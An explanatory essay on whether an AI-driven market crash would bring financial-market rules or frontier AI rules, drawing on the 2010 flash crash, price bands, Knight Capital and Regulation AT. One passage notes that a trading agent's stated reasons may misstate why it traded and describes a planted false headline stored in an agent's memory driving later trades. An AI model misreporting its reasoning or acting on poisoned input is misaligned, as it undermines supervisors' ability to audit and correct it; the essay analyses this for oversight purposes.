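# AI-driven market crashes: would the response be financial rules or frontier AI rules?

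## The question and the background it needs

An AI-driven market crash is a sharp fall in prices that AI systems cause, or make much worse, through their trading. It could be a flash crash, a very fast and deep fall that largely reverses within minutes or hours, like the one on US markets in May 2010. It could also last longer and do more harm if many AI agents sell the same assets at once, banks and funds that borrowed against those assets take losses, and a wider financial crisis follows. Either event would bring demands for new rules, which could come from existing financial regulators or from the newer and smaller body of law on advanced AI.

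Under sectoral regulation, each industry's own regulators make and enforce its rules. In finance, these are the securities, derivatives and banking regulators. Frontier regulation binds the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, whatever industry uses them. These are foundation models, which means that companies build many different products and agents on each one, as they do on the models behind ChatGPT and Claude.

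Suppose thousands of investors use AI agents that all run on one company's model. A false headline about a bank appears, the agents treat it as true, and they sell the bank's shares within the same minute. Governments could respond in one or more of three ways.

- Rules on markets and trading firms. A securities regulator could order brokers to limit how many shares a customer's agent can sell in a minute.
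- Supplier oversight, meaning powers of financial authorities over technology companies that serve financial firms. A central bank could require the model's developer to warn banks before it changes the model they use. In Britain such powers go by the name of critical third party rules.
- Frontier regulation. A legislature could require the developer to test every new model for this kind of mass selling before releasing it to anyone, including customers who have nothing to do with finance.

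A crisis is absorbed when existing financial regulators respond with rules on trading venues, trading firms or trades, and nobody writes a rule for the model's developer. Supplier oversight is a halfway case because it binds the developer, but only in its dealings with financial firms. It adds no duties when a hospital or a software company uses the same model.

### Orders, liquidity and market makers

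An order is an instruction to buy or sell. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept and waits for someone to take it, while a market order takes the best price available at once. An exchange keeps the waiting orders in a list called the order book. Liquidity is how easily people can trade without moving the price. Much of it comes from market makers, firms that continuously offer both to buy and to sell a share and earn the small difference between the two prices.

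If the order book for a share holds offers to buy 300 shares at $50.00, 300 at $49.90 and 400 at $49.00, a market order to sell 1,000 shares uses up all three, and the last trade happens at $49.00, 2 percent below the first. If market makers have cancelled most of their offers, leaving offers for only 100 shares at $50.00 and the next offers at $45.00, the same order drives the price down 10 percent, although nothing about the company has changed. Regulators usually limit such falls with a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts or limits trading when prices move too far.

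### Fixed rules and trading agents

Conventional trading algorithms follow fixed rules. A typical one splits a sale of 100,000 shares into small orders over a day, selling more when the market is busy and less when it is quiet. The rules may be complicated, but an engineer can read the code afterwards and find the line that produced an order.

A trading agent is an AI system that decides on and places trades with little or no human approval of each one. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes such an agent as a loop. Software gives a language model prices, news and sometimes charts, along with records of the agent's earlier trades. The model works out a possible trade in words, and may test it against a plan or revise it. Another module turns the result into orders, subject to risk limits, and the system stores the outcome in memory for the next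 round. An ordinary prediction model only forecasts a price or a return, and a person or another program decides what to do with the forecast.

Supervisors built their rules for the older kind of system. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that those rules assume that someone has written down the logic behind each decision, that the firm's own books hold the system's entire state, and that a tested version behaves the same way until the firm replaces it. Agents break all three assumptions. An agent gives its reasons as free text, which may misstate why it traded. It carries memory between sessions, outside the firm's books. It can also reach different decisions on identical inputs, and the company that hosts the model can update it, so the version a bank tested may not be the one now trading.

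Ren and colleagues follow a fictional example through these steps. On day 1, an altered headline about the chip company Nvidia reaches an agent, which stores a note that the outlook is positive. On day 3 the agent buys 2,000 shares, and two days later it adds another 1,000. A loss on day 9 then leads to a review. The order records show both purchases, but not that the altered headline from day 1 led to the second.

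Part of the case for frontier regulation is that one update from a central host can change the behaviour of agents at many firms. If an update causes a fault, no single firm can easily find it, and none can fix it at the source. The case for sectoral rules starts from the controls around the model. *AI in Trading*, a February 2026 review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private, market-led standards body, describes price limits, caps on order size and limits on a firm's total position. These controls operate outside the AI and check each order before it reaches the market, so they work even when nobody understands why the model produced that order.

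Their weakness is that they apply firm by firm. A hundred agents can each stay within their limits and still sell together. This is called herding, when many traders make the same trade at the same time, whether by imitation or because they reason alike. Herding is a greater concern under model monoculture, where many firms rely on the same model or a few similar ones and their errors coincide. FMSB describes a hypothetical case in the corporate bond market, where two market makers independently use agents that learn by trial and error. Both agents react to the same signal and withdraw their offers together, and prices drop sharply for a short time. FMSB regards this as the same problem that any highly automated trading system poses, and sees no clear need for separate AI rules.

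### How far trading agents are in use

The answer for 2026 depends on the market. In wholesale markets, where banks, funds and specialist trading firms deal with each other, FMSB found that firms most often used AI as a component of a larger system, for example to forecast prices and volumes or to estimate how easily a trade would go through. It understood that firms were not using generative AI, which produces text and other new content, to trade directly. Language models could still contribute indirectly by turning news and analysts' reports into a signal for other software. Human traders kept the power to intervene, and FMSB did not expect firms to hand that supervision to AI in the near term. These findings rely on what market participants said about their own practices, and they date from before several large retail brokers opened their accounts to AI agents.

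The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) gives a much higher figure: 52 percent of financial firms had adopted agentic AI. This combines the 29 percent that were running pilots with the 23 percent that had gone further, and it covers agents for any purpose, including sorting customer complaints. The report defines agentic AI as systems that pursue a goal through a series of autonomous steps, such as splitting a task into parts, calling on databases or other software, and revising the approach along the way.

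In the same survey, about four in ten of the firms that answered used AI of any kind for "trading and portfolio intelligence", mostly in pilots or development. The sample of 352 firms included 203 financial technology companies and leaned towards smaller institutions. Firms took part voluntarily between October 2025 and January 2026 and assessed themselves. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warns that firms keen on AI may have been more likely to respond. The 52 percent figure therefore shows that finance is getting used to agents, but it is a poor guide to how many of them trade.

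The survey is also relevant to monoculture because many firms used the same suppliers. Among the firms, 76 percent used models from OpenAI, 57 percent from Google and 35 percent from Anthropic, with many using more than one. Drafting emails with the same model will not make two banks trade alike, but if both later build trading agents, they will probably choose from a short list of suppliers.

Retail investors have gone further than the professionals. Robinhood (2026), a US broker, announced on May 27 that customers could connect their own AI agents to a dedicated account. Under its terms, agents may place orders without the customer's input on each one, and the company "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" them. Five days later, Interactive Brokers (2026) let customers draft trades in Claude but required them to approve each one. In *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading*,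 Inskip (2026) tested 14 brokers for the review site StockBrokers.com. By November 2, seven of them offered an official connection for agents, all launched that year. Inskip found that the seven differ widely in the checks they put between an agent and a live order.

| Broker | What stands between the agent and a live order |
|---|---|
| TradeStation | The customer confirms every order |
| Interactive Brokers | By default the agent drafts and the customer submits; since October, customers who qualify can let the agent trade alone in a separate cash-funded partition, where the company offers this |
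| Webull | The customer confirms orders sent through Webull's own server; on other connections the agent can trade alone within set limits |
| Robinhood | An outside agent trades alone by default, in its own account; an optional approval setting is still rolling out |
| Moomoo | Approval is a setting that the customer may switch on |
| tastytrade | Each order needs a dry run first, which an unattended agent can complete by itself |
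| Public | In one of its two products, the customer approves a strategy once and the agent then runs unattended |

A system that needs the customer to approve each order is closer to an adviser than to a trading agent. The others fit the definition, but the sums are small so far. On Robinhood's October earnings call, chief executive Vlad Tenev said customers had more than $250 million in agent accounts, and another executive put assets on the whole platform at nearly $400 billion, according to a Chinese-language transcript, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Agent accounts therefore held about 0.06% of the platform's assets. Agents on that scale could disturb a thinly traded share but are very unlikely to move the US market as a whole. Tenev also said use was accelerating.

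### AI trading crashes and falls in AI shares

The phrase "AI crash" can mean two things. One is a fall in the share prices of AI companies, which happens when investors decide the companies are worth less, for instance because they doubt that heavy spending on data centres will pay off. That can happen even if every trader is human.

A crash caused by AI trading stems from how the sellers' systems behave, and it could hit any asset, such as government bonds, wheat futures or a supermarket chain's shares. It can overlap with a fall in AI shares, since trading agents might deepen one that began for ordinary reasons. But the two call for different remedies. A fall in AI shares raises questions about company accounts and borrowing, which a rule on how models trade would not address.

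It is hard to establish whether agents built on foundation models have already caused a crash. FMSB says the risks exposed by past flash crashes came from failures of trading technology, not AI. To attribute a crash to agents, investigators would need to know which model was running, what it had read and stored, and what orders it placed. Ren and colleagues found no study of trading agents that recorded everything needed to reconstruct even one decision.

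### Why crises tend to go to the agency already in charge

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how governments respond to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a "focusing event" as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. Such an event pushes a neglected problem up the agenda and gives an opening to groups that had been losing the argument. The result depends a good deal on which groups are ready to use that opening. After earthquakes, Birkland found, an organised community of scientists and engineers pressed for measures to reduce future damage. Hurricanes had no comparable community behind them, and the debate stayed closer to disaster relief.

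A market crash fits the concept of a focusing event well, and the organised community in this case is the financial one. Securities regulators have rule-making powers, trading data and staff who know the exchanges, and they can often act without a new statute. Model developers are usually outside these regulators' perimeter, meaning the firms and activities they may legally supervise. An agency under pressure to act quickly will tend to regulate the firms it can already supervise.

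In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain why such arrangements last and how they end. They describe a policy monopoly, in which a small set of institutions controls an issue and a widely accepted idea of what the issue is about keeps others out. Their best-known case is civilian nuclear power in the United States. For years the Atomic Energy Commission and one joint committee of Congress ran it as a matter of cheap energy and technical progress. Critics recast it as a matter of danger and took their complaints to courts, state governments and other committees. The monopoly had already broken up by the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and Congress had abolished the commission in 1974.

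Both accounts rest mainly on American cases outside finance, so they suggest what to look for but cannot predict the outcome. They imply that the size of a crash would matter less than whether people come to see it as an AI accident or as another market accident, and whether an institution outside finance already has the authority and staff to act on it.

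## The 2010 flash crash and the circuit breakers that followed

The flash crash of May 6, 2010 is the closest precedent for a crash caused by trading agents. Automated trading was central to it, prices moved faster than people could follow, and financial regulators wrote the rules that followed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, and the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated the crash together. Their staffs published preliminary findings on May 18 and a final report on September 30, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

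### How prices fell and recovered

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors who own shares can sell E-minis as a hedge. If the index falls, their gain on the futures offsets part of their loss on the shares. Investors were already nervous that day. *Crash Cart*, Chilton's (2010) statement as a CFTC commissioner, described worsening economic news from Europe, heavy trading and, by mid-afternoon, sellers who struggled to find buyers.

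At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It used an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. *The Flash Crash*, a 2017 study of the futures market that day by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the staff report's account of the sale at length.

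A volume target is a sensible way to hide a large sale in a busy market, but it makes the algorithm sell more when volume rises, even if there are no new buyers. Suppose the target is 9% of the previous minute's volume. If the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute, the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If other traders then resell those contracts to each other several times and volume reaches 30,000, the algorithm sells 2,700, even though no new buyers have arrived.

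Something like this happened on May 6. Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade in fractions of a second and seldom hold a position for long. Others were arbitrageurs, who bought the cheaper E-minis and sold the matching shares and funds. Their trades spread the selling to the stock market. The high-frequency traders soon held as much as they wanted and started selling too. In the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27, by the staff's count, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of all volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings, because they were largely trading among themselves. The fund's algorithm, meanwhile, sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes.

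By 2:45:28 the order book held offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the amount at the start of the day. At that moment a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard pauses the market when a chain of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, would push the price too far. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

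Individual shares and exchange-traded funds (ETFs, which hold a basket of assets and trade like shares) fared worse. Many market makers had withdrawn, leaving only stub quotes in some order books. These are offers to trade at absurd prices, such as a bid of one cent, which market makers posted only to meet a formal duty to quote at all times. Some customers who had placed market orders therefore sold shares for a cent each. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. In testimony on May 11, the SEC reported that more than a quarter of all ETFs had briefly lost over half their 2 p.m. price. By 3:08 the E-mini had nearly returned to its level before the drop, and most shares had recovered too.

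After the market closed, exchange officials agreed on a common standard and cancelled trades at prices at least 60 percent away from the earlier price. Someone who had sold at a 50 percent discount therefore did not get the shares back.

### Who or what was to blame

CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, objected to the attention on the fund's sale. It described the 75,000 contracts as a genuine hedge and put them at 1.3 percent of the day's volume of 5.7 million. Daily volume is a poor comparison, though, because it counts a contract again each time it changes hands. The number of contracts that intermediaries were willing to hold matters more. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined net holdings of all the accounts that normally buy and resell within the day never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a twelfth of what the fund was trying to sell.

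Their study used records of every E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6, with an identifier for each account, to compare second by second how traders' holdings moved with prices. As prices fell, the high-frequency traders kept to their pattern from the three previous days, trading just ahead of price changes. On ordinary days they did about 34 percent of the selling that accepted existing offers to buy, but 55 percent of the last 100 contracts sold before the price ticked down. Slower market makers did change their behaviour during the crash. On this account, one sale too large for the intermediaries to absorb was enough to crash the market without a malfunction, and most of the algorithms involved behaved as usual.

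The paper's emphasis differs from the staff report's, but the two are not independent, because the staff drew on an early version of the paper. Kirilenko and colleagues also don't claim that their regressions show causation, since prices and holdings affect each other. Basic facts are also disputed. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's algorithm never sent orders that took the going price, but the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half its orders were market orders, which do.

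A third explanation emerged in April 2015, when police in London arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a British trader whom US authorities accused of spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders while intending to cancel them before they are filled. Large sell orders make other traders expect the price to fall, so they sell first, and the spoofer profits from the lower price.

The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that Sarao admitted running a program for more than four hours on May 6 that kept several very large sell orders a few price steps above the market. The program moved the orders whenever the price moved, modifying them over 81,000 times, and they made up 20 to 29 percent of the sell side of the order book. Sarao agreed to pay more than $38 million and pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The Los Angeles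 Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that a judge gave him a year of home detention in January 2020, after prosecutors praised his help in other cases.

Sarao may have left the market weaker, but the timing makes it hard to treat him as the main cause. He cancelled those orders at 2:40 p.m. New York time, and the steepest part of the fall came in the next five minutes. The court's findings also come from a settlement, so no trial tested how much his orders contributed. Almost ten years after the event, BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* called his share of the blame "a subject of considerable debate".

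### The new rules, from 2010 to 2012

The first remedy came five weeks after the crash, on June 10, when the SEC (2010) approved a rule that paused trading in an S&P 500 stock for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. The exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers, had proposed the rule. The pause applied on every exchange at once, so selling could not move from a halted market to an open one. The rule began as a trial, which let the exchanges adjust it.

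In September the SEC (2010) extended the pauses to the Russell 1000, a broader index, and to some ETFs. It also clarified the exchanges' process for cancelling mistaken trades, after the improvised cut-off in May. On November 8 the SEC (2010) in effect banned stub quotes. For shares the pauses covered, market makers now had to quote within 8 percent of the best price for most of the day. If the best bid for a share was $100, a market maker could bid $92 but no longer one cent. The limit was 20 percent near the open and the close, and 30 percent for shares the pauses did not cover. That month the SEC also adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers to run risk checks on customers' orders.

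The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains that single-share pauses began only after a trade at an extreme price, so one mistaken trade could halt trading in a healthy share. On May 31, 2012, the SEC approved a replacement called limit up-limit down, which blocks trades outside a moving price band. It took effect in stages from April 2013.

On the same day, the SEC approved changes to the market-wide circuit breakers, which were introduced after the 1987 crash. They had not tripped on May 6 because they required the Dow Jones Industrial Average to fall at least 10 percent, and it was down about 9 percent at its worst. Even a 10 percent fall would not have stopped trading that late in the day. The new version uses the S&P 500 instead of the Dow.

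| Fall in the S&P 500 from the previous close | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7 percent | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless the fall comes at or after 3:25 p.m. |
| 13 percent | The same again |
| 20 percent | Trading stops for the rest of the day, at any hour |

The S&P 500 fell more than 8 percent at its low in 2010, so the new rule would have halted the whole market.

The last measure was meant to improve the evidence available to investigators, who had taken almost five months to finish their report, partly because each market kept its own records. The SEC proposed a consolidated audit trail, a single database that follows each order from the customer's broker through to the trade or cancellation. It adopted the rule in July 2012 but did not approve the exchanges' plan for building the system until November 2016. By then, trading pauses, which addressed the symptoms, had been in place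 in one form or another for six years.

### The price bands on a $100 share

For an S&P 500 share trading at 11 in the morning, the exchanges' data processors calculate a reference price by averaging the prices of its trades over the previous five minutes, according to an SEC order in the Federal Register (2014). The band for large companies' shares is 5 percent either way, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved* (2012), so if the reference price is $100, the share can trade only between $95 and $105. For most smaller companies' shares at the same price, the band is 10 percent, or $90 to $110.

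Now suppose many investors try to sell at once. Sellers who would accept $94 cannot trade at that price, so the lowest offers collect at $95. If buyers take all of these offers within 15 seconds, trading continues. Otherwise, the share's home exchange pauses trading for five minutes, then reopens it with an auction, gathering orders and finding the one price that matches as many of them as possible. If that price is $93, it becomes the new reference price, and the band runs from $88.35 to $97.65.

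A slower fall may not trigger a pause. If the five-minute average falls to $98, the band moves to $93.10 to $102.90, and it can keep moving. The bands prevent a share's price from collapsing in seconds when its order book is empty, but the SEC never meant them to hold the price at any particular level.

The exchanges have revised the details many times. The original bands were twice as wide near the open and the close. When the SEC made the scheme permanent in 2019, it ended the doubling at the open but kept it for large shares from 3:35 p.m., when the band for a $100 share runs from $90 to $110. The New York Stock Exchange's general counsel sent the SEC the covering letter for a further revision on behalf of all the exchanges in the plan (Jarkowski, 2023, *LULD Plan 23rd Amendment*). The exchanges and the SEC do most of the work of maintaining the rule in this way.

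The price bands apply no matter who or what is trading. If a thousand AI agents sold the same share at once, they would hit the $95 limit just as one badly designed algorithm would. This is the strongest practical argument that existing rules could handle a flash crash caused by AI.

### August 2015 and March 2020

The bands seem to have helped in ordinary markets. *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility* (Hughes, Ritter and Zhang, 2017), a paper by SEC staff, compared trading under the bands with trading before any single-share pauses existed. Large, quick price reversals, which are typical of a small flash crash, were rarer under the bands. The paper found weaker evidence that the bands also worked better than the simple pauses of 2010.

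The new circuit breakers had their first hard test on Monday, August 24, 2015. After a steep fall in Chinese shares, the S&P 500 dropped more than 5 percent in the first minutes of trading and closed about 4 percent down. It never reached the 7 percent drop that triggers a market-wide halt. SEC staff counted 1,278 halts in individual securities that day, across 471 shares and funds. Most of the halts were in ETFs.

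In this case the halts added to the trouble. A market maker prices an ETF by adding up the value of the shares the fund holds, and limits its own risk by trading those shares. If some of them have not opened or are paused, the market maker cannot do either with confidence, so it widens its quotes or withdraws. The fund's price then falls to the lower limit of its own price band, and trading in the fund stops too. Some funds halted and reopened several times while the shares they held were worth far more than the funds' prices implied.

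One technical cause was the way the system set its first reference price. If a share had no trade in the opening auction, the system could use the midpoint between very distant quotes, and then enforce a band around that meaningless price. In April 2016 the SEC (2016) changed the reference price in such cases to the previous day's close. The exchanges later made their procedures for reopening a halted share more uniform.

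The market-wide breakers first halted trading under the 2012 rules in March 2020. As the Covid-19 pandemic spread, the S&P 500 hit the 7 percent trigger on four days within two weeks.

| Date in 2020 | Time of the halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | down 7.6 percent |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | down 9.5 percent |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | down 12.0 percent |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | down 5.2 percent |

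A working group of exchanges and other market firms reviewed the four halts and concluded that they had calmed trading without causing harm, though its members helped run the system they were assessing. However, the market closed below the trigger level on three of the four days. The halts gave investors time to think, but the pandemic was still a reason to sell. The market reached its low on March 23, the day the Federal Reserve promised to buy as many government bonds as needed to steady markets.

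Economists also have a theoretical concern about halts, which they call the magnet effect. Investors who fear being locked in sell before the trigger, which pushes the price towards it. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, presents a mathematical model in which the mere existence of a breaker lowers prices, raises volatility near the threshold and makes a halt more likely.

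China seems to provide an example. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute trading halt after a 5 percent fall and an early close after a 7 percent fall. Both triggered on January 4, the first day. On January 7, prices reached the 7 percent limit within a few minutes of trading resuming after the halt, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The authorities suspended the system the next day. The two thresholds were close together and Chinese shares often moved by several percent in a day, so the episode is better evidence against badly set breakers than against breakers in general. Still, AI agents that know the rules could rush to sell before a halt faster than people can, and a system that worked well in 2020 might work less well with them.

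### Why financial regulators could handle it alone

The 2010 crash required little from politicians. Prices recovered the same afternoon, no bank failed because of it, and the exchanges cancelled the worst trades. A rescue would have brought in Congress and the Treasury, but nobody needed one.

The SEC also had the powers it needed, because existing law let exchanges propose new trading rules and let the SEC approve them. Congress outlawed spoofing by name in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, but that act was mainly a response to the 2008 financial crisis, and its ban applies to people who trade.

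Regulators did not need to know what caused the flash crash to introduce price bands. A band blocks trades outside a set range, whether the cause is a fund's clumsy algorithm, fast traders reaching their limits, a spoofer in London such as Sarao, or some mixture of these. The bands had been in force for two years by the time US authorities charged Sarao. After an AI-driven crash, regulators could likewise tighten the bands without finding out whether one model had misled thousands of agents, and the model's developer might never have to answer for it.

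None of the measures adopted after the crash put duties on the companies that write and sell trading software, though a court eventually penalized one, a small Illinois firm called Edge Financial Technologies. Edge built a custom program for a customer whom Bloomberg Law identified as Sarao. The program kept his large orders at the back of the queue, where they were unlikely to trade, and cancelled them as soon as anyone took part of one. The court found that in 2013 Edge had knowingly aided spoofing, ordered it to pay $72,600 and barred it for two years from programming for traders in CFTC-regulated markets, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Illinois Software Development Firm to Pay Penalty and Disgorgement* (2020).

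The Justice Department brought criminal charges against Edge's founder, Jitesh Thakkar, in 2018 (*United States v. Jitesh Thakkar*), but the jury could not agree on a verdict. The CFTC then agreed to drop its own charges against him as part of the settlement with Edge (Rosen, 2020, *CFTC agrees to dismiss Chicagoland software developer Jitesh Thakkar*).

The CFTC called the Edge case the first of its kind, and it shows that a software supplier can be liable for what a trader does. But the liability depended on Edge's knowledge, since it had written the program for one customer and knew what he planned to do with it. A company that offers a general-purpose model to millions of users has no comparable knowledge of the few who connect it to a brokerage account. The precedent would probably not apply to such a company unless it had helped with a particular scheme.

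### The rules in late 2026

The price bands and market-wide halts remain in force, but the SEC is reconsidering other parts of the system. It has proposed rescinding the 2005 trade-through rule, which generally stops an exchange from carrying out a trade at a worse price than one displayed on another exchange. The rule has an exception called self-help, which lets an exchange ignore a rival whose systems are responding too slowly. Exchanges used it on May 6, and the SEC afterwards listed it as a topic for study. Without the rule, brokers would still have a duty to seek the best terms reasonably available for customers, but exchanges would no longer have to check each other's prices. In a fast fall, more orders might then trade at poor prices on one exchange while better prices were available on another. But the links between exchanges would also be simpler, with fewer points of failure. The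 price bands belong to a separate plan and would stay in force either way.

The SEC's chairman has also raised the idea of replacing the consolidated audit trail, which brokers and exchanges have long criticised for its cost and the amount of customer information it gathers. The present database can show that thousands of accounts sold the same share within a second, but it does not record which AI model, if any, chose to sell. A cheaper, less detailed replacement could make it hard to establish even that the accounts sold together. A replacement that recorded the model behind each order would give investigators their first direct way to tell whether those accounts were all relying on the same model.

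## Knight Capital and the attempts to regulate trading code

Price bands take effect only after a price has moved. The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, applies earlier, to the broker that sends the order. Its best-known test came on August 1, 2012, when faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders. Knight's trades made up about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. For years afterwards, regulators argued over whether to regulate trading code itself. That argument is the nearest precedent for a rule on the models behind trading agents.

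### Forty-five minutes at Knight

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier. Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped once the customer's order was complete. Knight retired Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.

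In July 2012 Knight updated the router for a new retail trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a colleague to check. When the programme began on August 1, orders carrying the setting started Power Peg on the eighth server, where it no longer had a counter to stop it.

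Over about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10 percent. The trading pauses introduced in 2010 helped little because many of the affected stocks never moved far enough to trigger one.

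Staff had a chance to prevent all this. From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff seldom read them. Once the trouble began, engineers went back to the earlier version of the code, a normal response to a bad update. But removing the new code from the seven healthy servers made things worse by starting Power Peg on those as well.

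### What the market access rule requires

Only brokers and other members can send orders straight to a US stock exchange. A customer who wants to trade directly uses a broker's connection and trades under the broker's identifier. Some brokers used to let such orders through unchecked, a practice known as naked access. The SEC's *Rule 15c3-5*, a guide for smaller firms, explains that the market access rule effectively ended it. Before an order goes out, the broker's systems must now check that

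- the order keeps both the customer and the broker within credit and capital limits set in advance
- its price and size are plausible, and it does not look like a duplicate
- it meets the legal requirements that apply before entry, and the customer may trade that security.

The broker must also review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

Knight checked orders entering its router but did not adequately check those leaving it. A simple comparison would have shown that 212 incoming orders had produced millions of outgoing ones. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could stop an order. Its main monitoring tool depended on people watching a screen that did not display the limits. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013)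 called its first enforcement action under the rule.

A broker could have run all of these checks without knowing what Power Peg was, which is why the SEC can hold a broker responsible for any algorithm behind an order, whoever wrote it. The rule covers the broker's own trades and those that customers direct themselves through its connection. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) requires the broker to keep the checks under its "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. The broker may buy risk software, but according to the National Law Review, SEC staff expect it to investigate the product, not just take the supplier's word. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* criticises firms that rely on suppliers' tools without understanding how they work.

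The same logic applies to AI agents. Robinhood states in its terms that it does not supervise customers' agents, but a contract with a customer cannot cancel a broker's duties to the SEC. Retail brokers often pass orders to a wholesale firm, as other brokers did with Knight. Whichever firm sends the order to the exchange must then check it, and that firm may not know that an agent was involved.

### From the broker towards the code

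Other rules went further into how firms build and run trading systems. In 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity). It requires exchanges, clearing houses and the largest off-exchange venues to test their systems and maintain enough capacity. They must also tell the SEC about disruptions and how they are fixing them, as Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal* (2020) notes. The regulation does not cover a broker's order router, like the one at Knight. The SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers in 2023 and dropped the plan in 2025.

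Since January 2017, FINRA has required staff at its member firms to pass an exam and register as securities traders if they are primarily responsible for designing or significantly changing a share-trading algorithm. For an agent built on a foundation model, the rule could cover the employee who writes the agent's instructions and connects it to the market. It would not cover the engineers who trained the model, because they do not work for a member firm.

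The European Union imposes the most detailed duties on firms that trade by algorithm. Since 2018, Article 17 of MiFID II, its main law on securities markets, has required these firms to have resilient systems and suitable trading limits. A technical standard called RTS 6 sets out the details. Before using or substantially updating an algorithm, a firm must test it away from the live market and show that it will not behave in unintended ways or add to disorderly trading. The firm must also check orders before they go out and have a kill switch that can cancel any or all of its unfilled orders. Wang and Saxena (2026) assess AI agents against these last two duties in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*. A firm that buys its software remains fully responsible and must know enough about the product to comply. The supplier has no duties under the standard.

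### The fight over Regulation AT

Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), the CFTC's proposal for futures markets, came closest to regulating the code itself. The first version, in December 2015, would have required trading firms to keep their source code and a record of who changed it, when and why. Cadwalader (2016), a law firm, noted that CFTC staff could have requested the code without a vote by the commissioners. After strong opposition, the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016) proposed a softer version. Neither version became law, and a much shorter rule replaced them.

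| | 2015 proposal | 2016 revision | 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks orders | Trading firm, broker and exchange | Trading firm or broker, and exchange | Exchange |
| New registration | Firms trading their own money by algorithm with direct access to an exchange | The same firms, if they trade enough | None |
| Access to source code | At the request of staff | By subpoena or "special call", both needing a vote of the commissioners | No new power; subpoena only |
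| Software from a supplier | Same duties as for the firm's own code | Supplier's certificate, checked by the firm | No specific duty |

The 2016 proposal set the registration threshold at an average of 20,000 contracts a day over six months, which would have added about 50 firms, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Approves Revisions to Proposed Reg AT*. The CFTC estimated that the regulation would cover about 120 firms in total. Some critics of the first version had expected it to force thousands to register.

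Supporters wanted access to code so that, after a disruption, investigators could find out what had gone wrong. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argued that nobody could reconstruct a manipulative algorithm from market data alone. The CFTC said it wanted firms only to preserve their code and produce it when needed, and had never wanted routine copies.

The leading opponent was J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a commissioner. In *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (2016), he pointed out that the CFTC could already obtain code by subpoena, which lets the owner challenge the demand. A special call would not allow that challenge, and it would be no faster, since it also needed a vote. Giancarlo also doubted that the government could keep the code safe, citing a breach at the federal personnel office that exposed 21.5 million records.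 He warned that other agencies would copy the rule and demand the code behind iPhones, Google's and Facebook's matching engines, and Tesla's driverless steering. He feared that a rule for one industry would become a rule for technology companies in general, which is roughly what supporters of frontier regulation might hope for after an AI-driven crash.

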